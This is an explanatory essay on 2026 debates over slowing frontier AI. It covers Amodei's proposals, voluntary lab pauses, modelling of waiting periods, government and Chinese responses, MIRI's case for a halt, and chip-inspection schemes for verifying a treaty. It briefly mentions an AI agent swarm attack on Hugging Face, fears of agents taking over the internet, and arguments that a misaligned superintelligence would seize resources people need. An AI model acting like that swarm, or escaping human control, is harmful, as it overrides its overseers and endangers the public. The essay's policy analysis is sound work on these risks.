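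By June, Amodei wanted binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that outside testers check powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He thought stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, but he didn't want to propose them before the evidence supported them.

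In September Amodei changed his position on speed, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet, and he insisted that every developer should act as if the incident had been its own. He believed that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

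In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". But he now wanted a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on how fast the frontier as a whole advances.

In less than a year he gave up the part of his January claim about slowing AI and kept the part about stopping it. He gives three reasons for keeping it: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. The last two are reasons not to want a pause and have no bearing on whether one is possible. The first counts only against a pause that China doesn't join. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary, asks him to say plainly whether he would want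 an indefinite pause that included everyone.

Amodei also runs one of the companies he wants to regulate, and it had sold shares to the public eleven days before the November essay. A law that slowed every company could protect a leader from its rivals, and warnings about a product's power can help sell it. But both of his reasons have some outside support. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

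### What the companies paused

Some of the pressure came from inside the companies. In late July 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees signed an open letter asking the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic said in a statement of support that society needed tools for pacing AI in order to prepare (reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

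The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI. This was a smaller request than the one made in 2023 because it was only for the tools, and people who disagreed about whether to use them could all sign it.

OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in a post about alignment and security. The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's wider pause in September, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved a release. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, gives the dates of Anthropic's other two delays. The table refers to two stages of training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, it learns by trial and error from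 rewards.

| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | General release of Mythos | About four months | Selected organisations began using it in April |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
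| Anthropic, August | Its riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
| OpenAI, September | Other training and testing of its most capable models, and the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Until it trusted its safeguards | AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |

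These cases refute the strongest form of the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. Two companies in a close race each stopped valuable work and remained among the leaders. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the September pause as coming "at a real competitive cost".

These pauses are much weaker evidence that anybody can slow frontier AI development. Each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and each kept releasing or developing other models. OpenAI's pauses also followed alarming events, when staff and customers would readily accept a halt. Anthropic's November delay may be more informative, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. According to The Straits Times, the company moved staff to security work during the delay and was prepared to extend it if the results weren't satisfactory by January.

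Outsiders can't easily confirm any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. It accepts that the company moved something, because the share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Investors apparently didn't mind the delay, since the shares rose about 7% on the morning it made headlines.

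OpenAI complained that it had to make these decisions without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable standards. It has therefore begun to publish the perplexity of its models, which measures how well they predict text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. More capable models generally score lower. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as the shared measure for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

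A shared number would make promises easier to compare. But two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they learn from later training. For example, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, and would let companies pass the first threshold only if people could still monitor what their models were doing.

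### How much time a waiting period would buy

Amodei's speed limit would require a company that trains a significantly better model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety and security work.

Two analyses estimate the effect using models from the AI Futures Project: Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Lifland's figures in the second row are for waits of 60 to 90 days, and Gould and Bostock's figure is for a 60-day wait.

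| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days or more | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's modelling suggests that the six-week postponement of pretraining matters even less, delaying dangerous capabilities by two or three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

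None of these figures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. If the trend between the last two rows continued linearly, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting about six months after every new AI model. That extrapolation is crude, and the agreement between the two analyses is weaker evidence than it looks because they use the same family of forecasting models. Nobody has yet seen AI research run without people, so those forecasting models can't be checked against experience.

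Häggström, who criticised Bostrom's models of timing, wants AI development to stop altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes, optimistically, that it will take six more generations of Claude to reach the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would then delay reaching it by twelve weeks, even if all research stopped during them.

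Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Inspectors can measure computing power, whereas a rule that blocks a model until it has adequate safeguards depends on somebody's judgement of what is adequate. The same disagreement recurs throughout the debate about pacing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody has settled what "pacing" means, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that their measures wouldn't bring. Leicht still expects governments to attempt some form of pacing, and worries that they will choose a bad one if nobody prepares a better one.

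### How governments answered

Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported Amodei's September essay within days of its publication. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, had already spoken against slowing down.

President Trump refused the call to slow AI. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that he said "whoever wins AI wins". He also described the call as a conspiracy, which the hosts discuss in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. Vice President JD Vance remarked that the companies were, in the words of TechRadar's headline, "begging the government to regulate them".

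Two weeks later, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei welcomed it because it encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and none of those provisions limits how fast a company may develop more capable models.

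Parekh writes that the American government acted more forcefully in June, when it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. If that account is right, a government that says it won't slow AI has already interrupted the sale of the most advanced systems. But stopping sales is easier than stopping development, because a company can keep training and using a model it isn't allowed to sell.

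Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone much further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was moving too slowly. This doesn't mean that the 64% would support a ban, since the poll asked for their opinion of AI's speed and not what they would give up to reduce it.

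The Chinese reaction was hostile at first. The *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. There were some grounds for suspicion, since his third step includes both coordinating with China and continuing to limit the chips it can buy.

Even so, the two governments agreed on 25 September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. Axios reported that Washington calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement refers only to an AI dialogue. The channel could help contain an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it doesn't commit either side to developing AI more slowly.

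### The case for halting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the best-known case for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals themselves. Whatever produces that behaviour may produce quite different behaviour in new conditions. Evolution similarly shaped humans to seek energy-rich food, but humans later invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence whose goals only resembled the intended ones would have uses for the land, energy and materials that people need, and would be able to take them. They also argue that nobody could learn from the first serious failure, because it would kill everyone.

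They conclude that no one should build superintelligence with anything like present methods. They want governments to put all large collections of AI chips under international supervision, outlaw research into more powerful techniques, and be prepared, as a last resort, to destroy a data centre whose owners refuse to comply.

The argument is mostly about whether lessons from weak systems will apply to much stronger ones. Amodei calls current models an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong, and thinks that careful developers can make the risk "very small". Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a method can work on every system people can test and still fail on the first one able to defeat them. Current evidence doesn't settle the question. It includes real misbehaviour that people caught and contained, which Amodei can cite as a chance to learn and his opponents can cite as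 a warning.

People can favour a halt without sharing their near-certainty. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement puts the burden of proof on the builders, and because the halt is conditional, the arguments against permanent stagnation apply to it only if the conditions could never be met. OpenAI now accepts part of this reasoning, since it says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control by building it.

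*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and supervise runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. People could keep using existing models. The researchers believe the treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written, but admit that new methods could weaken it and that the political will doesn't yet exist.

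*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a plan to slow AI, not stop it permanently. Governments would first agree internationally to hold AI below dangerous levels, then raise the limit as safety research caught up. A month later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that it may be better for the United States to begin with its own rules and extend them to other countries. In his latest version, Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate hard. If China proved determined to race anyway, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

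### How inspectors could check a deal

An agreement between rivals needs verification, because each would fear that the other was cheating. Most proposals rely on chips, which are easier to count than ideas. The procedure would have roughly four steps:

1. Governments register every advanced AI chip when it leaves the factory, with its owner and location. They can do this because so few firms make the chips and the machines behind them. Owners of chips already sold have to declare them.
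2. Owners move the chips into declared data centres. Inspectors visit these, while satellites and electricity records help to reveal others. A hundred thousand chips of the kind companies bought in 2024 use about as much power as 100,000 American homes.
3. Inspectors find out what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would regularly save a fingerprint of the model they were working on, and the company would hand over a record of its training. Inspectors would repeat small parts of that training and check that the fingerprints matched.
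4. Each government uses its intelligence services, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers to look for whatever the first three steps missed.

The third step doesn't require anybody to examine every chip. If a company secretly uses a fraction $f$ of the chips at a site and inspectors choose $n$ of them at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the guilty chips is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

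If 1% of a site's chips are in secret use, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the site holds ten thousand chips or a million.

That helps only with chips the inspectors know about. MIRI's draft would require registration of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the training cap of $10^{24}$ operations, so nobody could reach it quickly without a cluster large enough to require registration.

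A country could still keep some chips off the register. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. If China hid a tenth of its chips, a secret programme using them would have a fiftieth of the computing power the United States has now. That would be far too little to keep up in an open race, but it might eventually be enough if everyone else had stopped.

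Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because they make a fixed limit looser every year. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, then after five years a training run at the treaty's cap would match one about 180 times as large at the start. This is why the draft treaty also restricts research. But a better training method can begin as an idea on paper, and preventing people from developing it means watching researchers and limiting what they publish, which inspectors don't need to do to enforce a limit on data centres.

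Nobody can recall an openly released model, and improving a finished model takes far less computing power than making a new one. Governments would therefore have to sign an agreement before the most dangerous abilities appeared in any model, or ban open releases well before then. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the best ones by about four months, so if governments waited for a frightening demonstration at the frontier, they might have only a few months before anyone could download a similar model.

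Inspection can also expose secrets that have nothing to do with cheating. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says the evaluators have received less, partly because the companies want to protect intellectual property. Armed forces would be far more reluctant to admit a rival's inspectors. These obstacles don't make verification impossible, since states accepted inspections of their nuclear plants, but much of the equipment and procedure for AI doesn't exist yet. The employees asked in July for it to be built.

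### Would a slower America lose to China?

The most common objection to any slowdown is that a rival state would use the time to overtake the country that slowed down. Anthropic wrote in a paper on the two countries' prospects for 2028 that democracies must lead AI development because whoever leads will shape its rules. josefely supports a slowdown but argues that one country can't make it work alone.

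The objection depends on China continuing to move at its present speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to doubt that it would. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and they stay that close partly by relying on American work. Their developers train on the answers of American models (distillation), copy methods that have already succeeded and buy older training data cheaply. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, bases its estimate of the lead on computing power, of which the top American companies have about 16 times as much as the top Chinese ones. On past trends, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, but distillation seems to recover half of it.

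If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. Extra computing power also brings diminishing returns. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, American companies could give up half their computing power and lose only a quarter of the 13 months. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate alone without necessarily losing its lead.

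The conclusion depends heavily on its inputs. The Korea Times' national shares give the United States a five-to-one advantage, which the same conversion turns into a lead of seven and a half months instead of 13. Those shares cover whole countries, while the 13-month figure is based on the top companies. Nobody knows how much computing power China would gather in a single project if it saw a chance to win. China could also develop more methods of its own once it had fewer to copy.

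Even if the favourable figure is right, a country can slow down alone for only a limited time. A lead of about a year could allow something like the delay Amodei wants. But Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, and no estimate of the American lead is anywhere near that long. The rival-state objection is weak against a short unilateral slowdown, stronger against a long one, and doesn't apply to a verified agreement that includes the rival.

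### Nobody has agreed, but has anybody asked?

People who say an agreement is impossible often cite the lack of one so far, which is only weak evidence. Suppose that an agreement, if possible, has a 10% chance of being reached in any given year. Someone who in March 2023 thought there was a 50% chance that an agreement was possible should, after nearly four years without one, lower that to about 40%.

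The lack of a slowdown from 2023 to 2026 may be only weak evidence that AI can't be slowed, because nobody seriously tried for most of that period. In 2023 the leading companies didn't want a pause, and their governments didn't propose one. In 2026 several companies asked for coordination, but the American president turned them down. Washington is not known to have offered Beijing a mutual slowdown with inspections, and China's rejection of an American executive's essay doesn't show that it would reject a treaty.

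Beijing might reject a treaty as well. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a mutual deal. The threat might work, but it would also confirm the suspicion that Washington wants an agreement mainly to stay ahead. An offer to lift some chip controls in return for inspections would be harder to dismiss, but it would hurt the United States more if China cheated.

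The United States and China have made one relevant promise, agreeing in November 2024 not to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, as The Korea Times notes. This was easy to promise because neither country wanted to hand those decisions to a machine and neither had to admit inspectors. Slowing AI would require each to give up something it badly wants and to let the other check that it had. Neither has offered to do this, so there is no direct evidence of how the other would respond.
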